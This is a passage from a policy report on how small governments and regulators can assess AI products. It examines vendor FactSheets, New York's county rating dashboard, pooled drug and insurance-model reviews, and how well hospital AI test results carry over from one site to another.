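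The answers on performance matter most to a buyer, and they were the worst. Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no results at all, and in 18 of those the vendor named a metric but gave no figure for it. No vendor got full marks, which required explaining how it had tested the system, what it found, who did the testing, and when it would test again. Some vendors gave other figures, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which may interest a buyer but don't show whether the reports are accurate.

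Even the real performance figures are hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and the maker of a chatbot for office staff reported 79.5%, with a target of 90%. None of the 39 vendors had tested on a public dataset. Suppose two equally good benefits chatbots each answer 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones correctly. If one vendor's test has five easy questions for every hard one, its chatbot scores 90%. If the other vendor's test is half easy and half hard, its chatbot scores 80%. A county comparing the two forms would pick the vendor with the easier test. Small tests also give imprecise scores. At the usual 95% confidence level, a score of 90% on 50 questions is compatible with a true accuracy from 78% to 97%.

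The forms still contain useful information about scope. One vendor of a chatbot for residents wrote that it trained its AI on information its government customers had already published on their websites. The researchers gave this answer two points out of three because it doesn't name the governments or the pages. The caseworker in the invented county would still find it very useful. She knows the benefits office moved in March and nobody has updated the web page, so she could tell that the chatbot is likely to send people to the old building.

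### Why vendors leave the boxes empty

Vendors gave the researchers several reasons for their caution. They assume that anything they write to a government will become public. "Everything's FOIAed," one said, meaning that a competitor could obtain the form under public records laws such as the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Another vendor wouldn't describe its methods because they gave it an edge over competitors. Many also build on other companies' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and don't know what data those models were trained on.

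These reasons explain the missing training data much better than the missing results. Publishing a chatbot's error rate on food-assistance questions wouldn't reveal how the vendor built it, and a firm that rents its model from OpenAI can still test its own product. Vendors probably have other reasons to leave out results. They may not have run a proper test, may have disliked the outcome, or may see no reason to publish a number when most competitors don't. Kuehnert and colleagues don't try to infer motives from the forms.

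The interviews suggest that many vendors see the form mainly as an advertisement. The coalition's registry is searchable, and one vendor said its aim was to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors must complete a FactSheet to join the coalition, but the coalition mostly checks that the form is complete, so a vague answer can pass. Some buyers don't mind. For example, a finance specialist from a city of just over 20,000 people, the smallest place in the study, didn't care how the AI worked and wanted to know how it would solve the problem. That is sensible for a buyer with no technical staff, as long as someone else has checked that the AI does solve the problem.

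### A form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that buyers should use a FactSheet to start a conversation with the vendor. If the vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can ask who does the review and what they look for. One privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer as a "gotcha". *New research*, a TechBetter summary by co-author Ravit Dotan, advises agencies to judge a form by whether it is informative enough to start a discussion, and to expect fuller answers as the relationship grows.

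This fits what the 39 forms contain, and it is probably good advice for a city with a privacy office. It is less useful to the invented county, which needs the form because it has no time for conversations and wouldn't know which follow-up questions to ask. It also gives up much of the time a shared form would save. If each of 30 counties spends three hours questioning the chatbot's vendor, the counties spend 90 hours in total, and so does the vendor.

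The coalition could use the weekly meetings it already runs between vendors and public buyers to ask follow-up questions once for everybody, then circulate the replies. But the vendor in the privacy specialist's story was frank because it trusted one customer. A vendor that knows its reply will go to 900 agencies has the same reasons to be cautious as it had when it filled in the form.

The researchers are firmer about the form's limits. They asked interviewees about a "GovAI Stamp of Approval" with higher badges for better forms, but they advise the coalition, which has considered certifying products, not to base any certification on FactSheets alone. They suggest combining them with independent audits, trial runs, system tests and the experience of past buyers. A badge based on the rubric would also reward disclosure rather than performance. A vendor that carefully documented a chatbot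 with a 30% error rate could get full marks, while one with an excellent chatbot and a carelessly completed form would get the minimum.

The sample probably makes vendors look better than they are, because it includes only companies that chose to join a transparency effort. The researchers partnered with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in its meetings, which makes their criticism more credible. They decided which answers counted towards which part of the rubric, so another team might have scored a few forms differently, but half the vendors would still have reported no results.

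Training local staff also helps much less when they have only these thin forms to read. In the earlier example, an untrained employee with a pooled test report prevented 12% of bad purchases. With only a FactSheet, which reveals a serious fault 10% of the time instead of the report's 80%, she would prevent 1.5%. Training her to understand 80% of what she reads would raise that only to 4%.

### New York's county ratings

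The researchers suggested that governments tell each other how their purchases had gone, and New York's counties have built a website for doing so. It grew out of a summit that the New York State Association of Counties (NYSAC) held in July 2025, where county leaders wanted vetted AI tools. According to NYSAC's member guide, *GovAI Trustmark*, the association then formed an advisory group of six county officials, who chose the criteria and tested them on the first tools. Their counties ranged from Genesee, with fewer than 60,000 residents, to Westchester, with about a million. The contractor CAI built the dashboard under a one-year pilot and would like other states to copy it.

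According to NYSAC's March slides, *GovAI Trustmark Webinar* (2026), each county has one evaluator, preferably its chief information officer, IT director, security chief or AI lead. The evaluator decides whether a tool's cost is acceptable, whether its benefit is worth the effort, and whether it is secure. If it passes all three checks, the evaluator scores it out of ten. Anyone else in the county can sign up to read the results.

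The published accounts differ on what the evaluator scores. The March slides list risk, security, ease of use and the product or its vendor. CAI's *New York counties navigate AI adoption with the GovAI Trustmark dashboard* lists data (30%), risk (30%), ease of use (20%) and product evaluation (20%). The group may have renamed a criterion in the spring, or the two names may cover the same questions. The difference matters to a buyer because a vendor can keep data secure and still train its models on what residents type.

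Weighted scores have a more general weakness. The table compares two invented chatbots using CAI's weights and assumes that the evaluator marks each criterion out of ten.

| Criterion | Weight | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 30% | 4 | 7 |
| Risk | 30% | 8 | 8 |
| Ease of use | 20% | 10 | 7 |
| Product | 20% | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 100% | 7.6 | 7.3 |

Chatbot A handles residents' data badly but scores higher overall because it is pleasant to use. A tool that scored one for data and ten for everything else would still total 7.3. The security gate would stop some tools with poor data practices, but it isn't clear that it would stop a vendor with strong passwords and a bad privacy policy. Counties that open the full evaluation can see the separate marks, but a department head who wants Chatbot A will quote the 7.6. The advisory group could fix this by requiring at least a six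 on each criterion before it shows a total.

Neither list of criteria includes accuracy. Evaluators may consider wrong answers under "risk" or "product", but two evaluators could easily weigh them differently.

### Ratings from users

CAI describes the platform as "structured testing and knowledge-sharing", but no account of it mentions a common set of test questions or a measured error rate. The officials who run it mostly talk about experience. For example, Marguerite Beirne, Westchester's chief information officer, said in Route Fifty's *New York counties to roll out AI assessment tool* that counties should rate each tool and "let us know their experience". The ratings are therefore judgments by people who use or manage the tools, guided by a shared checklist.

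Users are good judges of whether staff gave up on a tool after a week, whether the vendor answers the phone, and whether the price went up at renewal, but they are poor judges of occasional errors. If the benefits chatbot gives a wrong answer 3% of the time, an IT director who tries it with 20 questions has a 54% chance of seeing no errors, and may not recognise one that appears. The residents who get wrong deadlines won't report them to the IT director. The caseworker who could spot a wrong deadline can read the ratings but can't submit one unless her county makes her its evaluator.

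There are also very few ratings so far. In June 2026, CAI counted 20 completed evaluations, 27 tools and 85 users from 32 of the state's 62 counties. CAI (2026), a press release from July 15, gives the same numbers of evaluations and users but only 20 tools. Either way, that is at most about one evaluation per tool, so a rating that looks statewide is usually one official's opinion. If two careful officials would typically differ by a point when rating the same tool, the gap between a 7.6 and a 7.3 means nothing. The officials who rate a tool also tend to be the ones who chose it, and counties that considered the tool and turned it down have less reason to write it up.

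The association's guide calls the dashboard a "practical, peer-informed resource". Others have described it in stronger terms. NACo, the national association of counties, advertised a webinar on the Trustmark as an "AI certification framework" that counties nationwide could use, and the July press release calls the ratings "peer-reviewed". Here that means an official in another county filled in the form, not that independent experts checked the work, as in scientific peer review.

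The ratings get most of their value from the fact that everybody can see who gave them. Meghan Cook, a state homeland security official, told Route Fifty that many of the people involved have known each other for 20 years and already call each other. An official in a small county who sees that Monroe County uses a tool can phone Monroe's security chief to ask what went wrong, and will know how far to trust the answer. The July press release doesn't explain how a platform for strangers in other states would reproduce that familiarity.

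The dashboard may also help officials who lack the authority to block a purchase. Mark LaVigne, the association's deputy director, expects it to help officials resist pressure from department heads and legislators who have seen a tool demonstrated at a conference. An IT director with no formal power to stop a purchase could point to a poor rating from a county her colleagues respect. Supporters of the purchase could also cite a good rating to argue against her.

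Daniel Krebs, Monroe's security chief, told NYSAC that the right level of use might differ between Monroe and Albany. Most of the first tools he and his colleagues rated were general assistants for staff, such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini, which do roughly the same job in every county office. A benefits chatbot that draws on local web pages is harder to rate for someone else. The group held off on transcription tools at first because of legal problems with privacy and security, but transcription had become one of the platform's categories by the March webinar.

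### What a county without experts can use

The two tools together help most with contract terms. A county can check a FactSheet to see whether the vendor lets customers refuse an updated model, and it could attach the form to its contract so that a false answer becomes a breach. New York's counties can also see each other's purchasing documents on the dashboard.

| Task | AI FactSheet | GovAI Trustmark |
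|---|---|---|
| General testing | Vendor's own results, in fewer than half the forms | Users' impressions |
| Local testing | No, but may show where the system gets its answers | No, but shows which county to phone |
| Contract terms | Yes | Yes, from other counties' documents |
| Monitoring | Vendor's description of its updates | Only if evaluators revise their scores |

Neither does much for monitoring. By December, a rating from March may describe a model that the vendor has since replaced.

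The biggest gap is in general testing, where a pool should have the most to offer, and filling it might not take many experts. The coalition could write 600 questions about the federal food-assistance rules, with correct answers, and have every vendor of a benefits chatbot report its score on 400 of them. Vendors could then not choose an easy test. They might tune their chatbots to the questions they had seen, so the coalition would keep the other 200 for its members.

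Each county could put 20 of the held-back questions to the chatbot and count the wrong answers, and the coalition would tell it how many should worry it. If a vendor truthfully claims 95% accuracy, a county will get five or more wrong answers out of 20 in only about one of every 400 checks. The caseworker could do this in an afternoon. Her check would catch a chatbot that is wrong 30% of the time in about three cases out of four, but it would usually miss one that is wrong 15% of the time. Ten counties that drew different questions and shared their counts would cover all 200. A chatbot that was wrong 15% of the time would then give about 30 wrong answers, compared with about 10 if the vendor's claim were true. The counties could also monitor the chatbot to some extent by repeating the check after each update. The caseworker would still have to write the questions about the heating fund.

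## Expert evaluation done once for many regulators

A vendor can sell a chatbot without filling in the performance box on its AI FactSheet, but a drug company can't sell a drug without submitting evidence for it. Regulators of medicines and insurance can demand a complete file, but many are too small to employ experts to judge every part of it. Some of them share the technical work, and their experience is the best available evidence on whether a joint body can do what its members can't do alone.

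### Drug reviews in southern Africa

Namibia's medicines regulator has 17 staff, eight of whom assess applications from drug companies (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*, 2022). An application is a long dossier on how the company makes the drug and, for a copy of an existing drug, whether the body absorbs it in the same way. In 2013 Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began to assess dossiers together in a scheme called ZaZiBoNa, after the first two letters of each country's name. All four had backlogs, high staff turnover and little capacity to assess complex products such as biological drugs. The scheme now includes all 16 members of the Southern African Development Community. Nine are active members, which must have their own assessors and inspectors. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory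 Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* (2024) lists the other seven as non-active members or observers.

*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the drug reviews work. A company sends the same dossier and a fee to each country where it wants to sell the drug, and at least two of those countries must be active members. A coordinator picks one country to review the dossier and another to review it again, and the World Health Organization (WHO) checks the quality of both reports. Assessors from the active members discuss the reports at a quarterly meeting. After about two rounds of questions to the company, they recommend that countries register or reject the drug. Each country then makes its own decision, because ZaZiBoNa has no legal powers. This helped ZaZiBoNa grow quickly, since members kept their fees and sovereignty.

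The labour saved depends on how many countries receive the dossier. Suppose each country would otherwise assign one assessor to it. If the company files in nine countries, two reviews replace nine, a saving of 78%. If it files in only two, the countries still do two reviews, so they gain a second opinion but save no labour.

By October 2019, ZaZiBoNa had considered 289 products and finished with 203. It recommended 56% of these and rejected 20%, and the companies withdrew the other 24%. The assessors therefore did not approve products automatically, although 95% of the products were generics, which are the easiest kind to review. The target was a median of nine months from the start of the joint review to a recommendation, including the time companies took to answer questions. The scheme met this target every year from 2014 to 2019 except 2018, when the median was 18 months.

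By December 2021 ZaZiBoNa had assessed 333 applications, with an overall median time of 12 months to a recommendation. Each country then has to act on the recommendation itself. Some members' own procedures took more than 650 days in 2020, or about 21 months, so if one of those countries takes ten months to act, the drug reaches patients no sooner than before. When Sithole and colleagues surveyed the nine active members in 2021, only two thought the scheme led to faster approvals.

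Nobody has published how often or how quickly members follow a joint recommendation. The 2022 paper recommends that members start reporting this. The 2020 paper found that some countries had sent the assessors' questions to companies late or not at all. Some companies sent different dossiers to different countries, which undermines the idea of a single review.

The regulators were much happier with what their staff had learned. All nine said the training had improved their assessors and the scheme had helped them build capacity. ZaZiBoNa seems to have been better at developing members' experts than at replacing them, which supports the case for in-house expertise. Its reviewers are the members' own employees, so it had little scope to replace them. Eight of the nine regulators said they had too few staff, and some countries sent inexperienced assessors. Zimbabwe assigned all 20 of its assessors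 to joint reviews, while the Democratic Republic of Congo assigned four of its 75. Five regulators complained of an unequal workload, and eight wanted a central unit to receive the applications, share out the work and deal with the companies.

### Relying on the World Health Organization

A company can ask a central team at WHO to assess a drug and inspect the factory, and WHO publishes a list of the products that pass. WHO calls this prequalification. According to *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device* (2025), it began in the 1980s to guide UNICEF's vaccine purchases and later expanded to medicines and diagnostic tests. Each country still has to authorise a product on the list before anyone can sell it there.

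A small regulator can use WHO's work instead of repeating it. Under the procedure described in *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*, the company sends the regulator the same dossier that WHO approved. The regulator also receives WHO's assessment and inspection reports, so it doesn't have to do a full assessment or visit the factory. In return, it promises to decide within 90 days of receiving the reports. ZaZiBoNa's members make no such promise, which probably explains part of the difference in results.

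*The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030* counts 403 rapid registrations between 2013 and 2018. The scheme covered 36 countries and the Caribbean Community, a group of 15 nations, for an average of about 11 per participant. The figure comes from the Gates Foundation, which employed at least two of the article's authors. The count leaves out applications that a country refused or decided late, so it doesn't show how often regulators followed WHO. *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* (2023) credits prequalification with speeding up Zimbabwe's review of a vaginal ring and a long-acting injection. Zimbabwean staff had also taken part in WHO's own assessments and inspections, so they knew how far to trust the reports.

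The list seems to separate good products from bad ones. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* (2016) cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 others. Companies with bad factories probably don't apply, so WHO's review probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Buyers can still use the list to choose safer medicines, whatever the reason for the difference.

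WHO's finding applies only to the product it reviewed. For diagnostic tests, *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* (2025) lists what must stay the same for a country to rely on the finding, including the version, manufacturing site, component suppliers, labelling and intended use. By the same standard, a review of a benefits chatbot would no longer apply once the vendor replaced the underlying language model.

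### Reviewing insurers' models

The nearest American example already involves predictive models, including machine learning, that insurers use to price car and home insurance. State insurance departments have to decide whether those prices comply with state law, but some have no one who can examine how a model works. Since 2019 they have been able to ask for help from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which is governed by the chief insurance regulators of the states and territories.

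Under NAIC's draft manual (2025), the department collects the insurer's documents and checks a shared database to see whether NAIC has already reviewed the model. If it hasn't, NAIC's staff offer a date within two working days. They then write a report and add it to the database, where every department that has signed NAIC's agreement can read it.

The reviewers start from checklists, which appear with insurers' comments in NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025). They ask what the model predicts, where the data came from, and how the insurer checked the data and chose the variables. They also ask why each variable would plausibly affect the risk of a claim. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, objected that such explanations are subjective, since insurers choose variables for their correlation with losses. NAIC's staff wanted to keep the requirement. It takes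 an expert to know to ask for these explanations, but an ordinary official can partly judge them, because anyone can recognize a strange one.

NAIC's staff don't recommend accepting or rejecting the model, and they don't write the objections that a state sends to an insurer. They also don't separately analyse whether the model disadvantages a protected group. The state applies its own law, and under the agreement it signs, the report doesn't replace its judgment. The department must still put any technical questions in the report to the insurer, understand the answers and decide. NAIC helps by reviewing the insurer's replies, and its *2025 annual report* describes a series of training videos on the most common type of model.

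The service is free, but NAIC rations it. The draft limits each state to two new models a month. It gives priority to the 20 largest insurance groups and to outside vendors that operate in at least ten states, and keeps four places a month for states that must decide quickly, often within 30 days. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, another trade group, argued that size is a poor guide to risk because large insurers can afford better modellers. That is a reasonable objection, although a mistake in a large insurer's model affects more people. Any pool that tests AI for counties would also have to choose which systems to test first, and the invented county's chatbot might come from a vendor too small to get priority.

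Insurers also told NAIC that its reviews tended to be slower than the states' own, and the mutual insurers' group urged state departments to rebuild their in-house staff. Insurers have an obvious interest in quick approvals, but the annual report says that NAIC had made faster reports a priority for 2025. NAIC also changed its process so that a state needs fewer reports before it can approve a model.

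Some departments sign the agreement as a precaution, in case their own modelling expert resigns. Outsiders can't tell how well the arrangement works overall, because the reports are confidential, NAIC doesn't reveal which states have signed, and it hasn't published how often states act on the findings.

### A shared examination of insurers' AI

NAIC's price reviews don't cover the AI that insurers use to handle claims, detect fraud or talk to customers. In March 2026, 12 states began trying out a common set of questions about these uses. The questions have four parts, covering how much AI the insurer uses, how it governs that AI, how its high-risk systems work and what data they use (the law firm Foley, *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*). *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported heavy criticism from trade groups before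 the trial started.

The states share the questions, but each conducts its own examinations. Each state could change the questions, and some added them to examinations they had already planned while others sent them out separately. According to minutes that NAIC (2026) published from a June meeting, the regulators held weekly calls, took training in data science and coordinated so that an insurance group wouldn't get the same request from several states. At least one state had reached the part on high-risk systems, while others hadn't yet sent anything.

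The results so far are about the questionnaire. Regulators and insurers wanted clearer definitions, including of the systems important enough to report. Some insurers thought parts intended for financial examinations were about consumer protection instead. In August, according to minutes in NAIC (2026), a Florida official called the pilot effective because of the strong collaboration between states. The minutes don't record what the states learned about any insurer's AI. By then NAIC had renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, and the group planned to adopt a final version at NAIC's autumn meeting. NAIC's summary of the changes, *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, says that under the new text, states decide which companies to question by following their existing handbooks. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the scope is widening.

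A questionnaire shares some of the weaknesses of the AI FactSheet, but insurance examiners have legal authority over the companies, so they can follow up in ways that a county can't. Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best told the August meeting that the most consistent answer he gets from insurers about governance is that a human is in the loop. He suggested asking for an example in which a person challenged the AI's result, changed it or stopped the process. An examiner or a county purchasing officer could ask that without any training in modelling.

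### Europe's pools of experts

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, mainly to advise the European Commission on general-purpose models, such as those behind many chatbots. National authorities may also call on the experts to help them enforce the Act, and may have to pay a fee. They have probably had little reason to ask for help so far, because the duties on makers of high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. The panel therefore offers almost no evidence yet on whether small countries would use such a pool, or whether a fee would deter them.

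Europe's privacy regulators have used theirs more. They work together through the European Data Protection Board, whose Support Pool of Experts hires outside specialists for projects that national regulators need. One project, requested by Spain's regulator, produced Gemma Galdon Clavell's 2024 checklist for auditing AI. An auditor following it documents the model, maps the wider system, looks for the points where bias could enter, tests for bias and publishes a report. In 2025 the pool published Isabel Barberá's guide to privacy risks in language models, which works through the example of a customer service chatbot. The pool has also produced software that regulators can use to check websites.

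These projects give every regulator a method, but each regulator still needs someone to apply it. A small authority that follows the checklist has to get the model's documents from the company and run the tests itself. The privacy regulators' pool is therefore more like the GovAI Coalition's templates than WHO's review. It would suit a regulator with one capable technologist and too little time to develop its own procedure.

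### What carries over to AI sold to counties

The joint reviews of medicines and insurance models have several things in common, and AI bought by local governments shares only some of them.

| Condition | ZaZiBoNa | WHO | NAIC model reviews | AI sold to counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members keep the legal decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The product is the same everywhere | Yes, if companies file the same dossier | Yes | Mostly, though some models have state versions | Only in part |
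| Reviewers see the full file | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the state | No |
| Funding is steady | Members and donors share the cost | Insecure in 2016 | Free to states, but limited | No such body to fund |

Leaving the decision with each member is the easiest condition to meet. A county could read a joint report and still refuse to buy. But the pool would share ZaZiBoNa's weakness, because excellent work can have little effect if members may ignore the findings or delay acting on them. A promise like WHO's 90-day one is a simple remedy. Counties could agree, for example, to tell the pool within a month whether they had switched off a chatbot that failed its test, and if not, why.

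The product is a harder problem because the model under a benefits chatbot may be identical in 300 counties while the web pages and instructions around it differ in each. Showing that a good result in one county holds in the next would take separate evidence. Imsirovic told NAIC that a company could also change the risk without changing the model, by giving it more time, better tools or wider permissions. He cited the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave AI models ten times the computing budget on simulated cyberattacks and saw their performance rise by 59% with no retraining. A chatbot evaluator would have to do what WHO does and attach its finding to one version with one set of tools. The finding would lapse when either changed, so vendors would need to announce their updates.

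That makes testing expensive. At the invented price of $60,000 per evaluation used earlier, covering ten chatbots that each change three times a year would cost $1.8 million. If all 900 agencies in the GovAI Coalition split that equally, each would pay $2,000, though many don't run a benefits chatbot and would have no reason to pay. Funding isn't entirely secure in the older fields either. WHO's programme was struggling to find sustainable funding in 2016, and ZaZiBoNa's hosts take turns paying for its meetings.

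The biggest difference is that counties don't get a file from the vendor. Medicines and insurance regulators get one because they can keep a product or a price off the market. A county can only decline to buy, and thirty counties together can only each do the same. A cooperative purchasing programme has more power, because it could refuse to list a chatbot until the vendor gave an evaluator its test results, its list of known faults and access to the product. A state could go further and require the file for every public sale. Even insurers, which are much larger customers than counties, can struggle to get this kind of access, since Imsirovic said that rights to test a vendor's system and to get notice of updates can be hard to obtain.

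How much expertise a county would still need depends on what the evaluator provides. WHO gives a small regulator something close to a yes, and the regulator mainly has to check that the product it is reviewing is the same one. NAIC gives a state a list of technical concerns, which describes a complicated model more accurately but takes more expertise to use. For a three-person IT office, a short finding tied to a stated use would be the most useful, such as "this version answered 96% of food-assistance questions correctly in English and 88% in Spanish". Someone in the county would still have to decide whether 88% is good enough and check the heating fund.

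No body appears to do this for local governments now. The closest in form is GovRAMP, a nonprofit formerly called StateRAMP, which lets state and local governments rely on one security review of a cloud product. Its reviews cover whether a vendor protects its data and systems, so a secure chatbot that gives the wrong appeal deadline could pass. National institutes such as the UK's test what the most advanced models can do, including in cyberattacks, but not whether they answer questions about county benefits correctly. *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device* raises the possibility of extending WHO's prequalification scheme to medical AI, which could one day help small hospitals and health regulators. WHO would first need to rewrite its rule that a prequalified product must stay unchanged.

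## Whether a test result holds in another place

A pill works much the same in Zambia as in Namibia, so regulators in both countries can rely on one review. But two counties can run identical software and get very different results. The results depend on what staff type into the records, how often the problem the software looks for occurs, which settings the office chooses, and what people do with the answers. In the earlier cost example, pooling saves much less if even a third of an evaluation is specific to each county. Hospitals have the best evidence on how much of a test carries over, because they later find out whether a patient had the disease the software predicted.

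### One fraud detector, two counties

Suppose a pool tests software that flags suspicious benefit claims. The software catches 90% of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of honest ones (its specificity). Two counties buy it and each run 10,000 claims through it.

| | 10% of claims are fraudulent | 1% of claims are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 900 | 90 |
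| Honest claims | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Honest claims flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 15% |

The software performs equally well in both places, but in the second county more than five in six of the people it flags are honest. The share of cases that are fraudulent is called the base rate. If p is the base rate, the share of flags that are right is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

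A county could put its own base rate into this formula to get a local answer from a shared test. Most counties don't know their fraud rate, though, and the only reliable way to learn it is to investigate a random sample of claims. The county also has to decide whether 15% is acceptable. It may be acceptable if a flag prompts a caseworker to phone the family, but not if it stops the family's payments.

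A bigger weakness of the formula is that it assumes the 90% and the 95% are the same everywhere. Hospitals have found that such figures vary from place to place.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

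In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The model scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18% of all patients. Twelve percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

One teaching hospital might have been unusual, so in 2023 a team from three universities compared how the Epic sepsis model did at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model's scores, listed by Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, ranged from 0.54, barely better than a coin flip, to 0.72. It scored 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and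 0.72 at both of the hospitals with the least sepsis. Sepsis rates don't explain all of the variation, since the model scored 0.70 at a hospital with a rate of 8.2% and 0.60 at one with 6.5%. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because very sick patients look septic even when they aren't. The team suggested that the model might be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases. If so, a test at a famous teaching hospital could make the tool look worse than it would be in a small one.

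Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's tools. The table gives AUROC scores for the five tools with more than one outside study.

| Tool predicts | Epic's own figure | Outside studies combined | Range across outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
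| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Some of the lowest scores come from unusual groups, such as COVID-19 patients. Even so, a buyer who knew only the vendor's figure would have expected too much from most of these tools, and a single outside test would often have given a more realistic estimate. All 11 outside results for the sepsis model in this review fell below Epic's range. A pool could provide such tests, but their warning wouldn't have been right everywhere. A later study found a site where the same version scored 0.84.

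Test results differ between sites partly because testers define and count outcomes differently. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined a year of visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. When only sepsis that began within six hours of the alarm counted, 7.6% of alarms were right, but when sepsis at any time during the stay counted, 31.4% of the same alarms were right. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's performance varied substantially with the official definition of sepsis used. A pool can remove this source of confusion by setting one definition and one way of counting for all its members.

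Staff behaviour affects the results too. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that researchers there suspected the model was picking up clinicians' own suspicions. In Houston, half of the alarms for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. A model like this would do well in tests at a hospital with alert doctors but would help least at a hospital without them.

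### A better model that still needs local settings

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different statistical method and that Epic can fine-tune on each hospital's past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four large health systems in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and beat the first version at every site. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

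So advice to upgrade would have carried over from any of the four sites to the others, but the alarm setting would not. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alarm at a score of 14, and Emory, in Georgia, at a score of 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases.

At those settings, the share of alarms that were correct also varied, from 13% at Michigan to 20% at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland where sepsis was less than half as common. Based on the fraud example, we would expect Michigan to have the higher share because sepsis was more common there. If Michigan had put MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity into the formula with its own sepsis rate, it would have expected nearly 40% of its alarms to be correct, about three times the true figure. Correcting for the base rate wasn't enough, because the model was worse at distinguishing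 patients with sepsis from those without it at Michigan.

Local procedures, such as how quickly a laboratory returns blood counts, affected how useful the software was, and examining the software alone would not have revealed this. Epic advises against relying on a score from the first hour unless the patient's blood count has come back. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients developed it in that first hour without a blood count, so they had no usable score, compared with 10% at Emory.

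All four systems fine-tuned the model before switching it on, so the study doesn't show how it performs without that step. They are also large organisations with their own informatics researchers. A rural hospital that installs the standard version might do better or worse than any of them.

### Which hospitals check

Hospitals can check whether an AI model works on their own patients, but many don't. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises a *Health Affairs* study based on a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those that bought them, as did richer hospitals and members of multi-hospital systems. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always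 test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons the researchers gave for not testing, including cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that testing isn't required.

In the next year's survey, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) counted slightly differently. They reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that, among hospitals using predictive AI, the share testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The share rose from 66% to 76% among system members but showed no sign of progress among independent hospitals, where it went from 44% to 41%. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI at all, so the group is small and the drop may be noise.

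The survey question was whether anyone had evaluated a model using data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital in a large chain could answer yes because a central team had tested the model on the whole chain's patients. The 76% therefore probably partly reflects pooling. It suggests that shared staff get testing done, but it can't show whether anyone checked that the chain's result held in its smallest hospital. The answers were also self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals surveyed replied.

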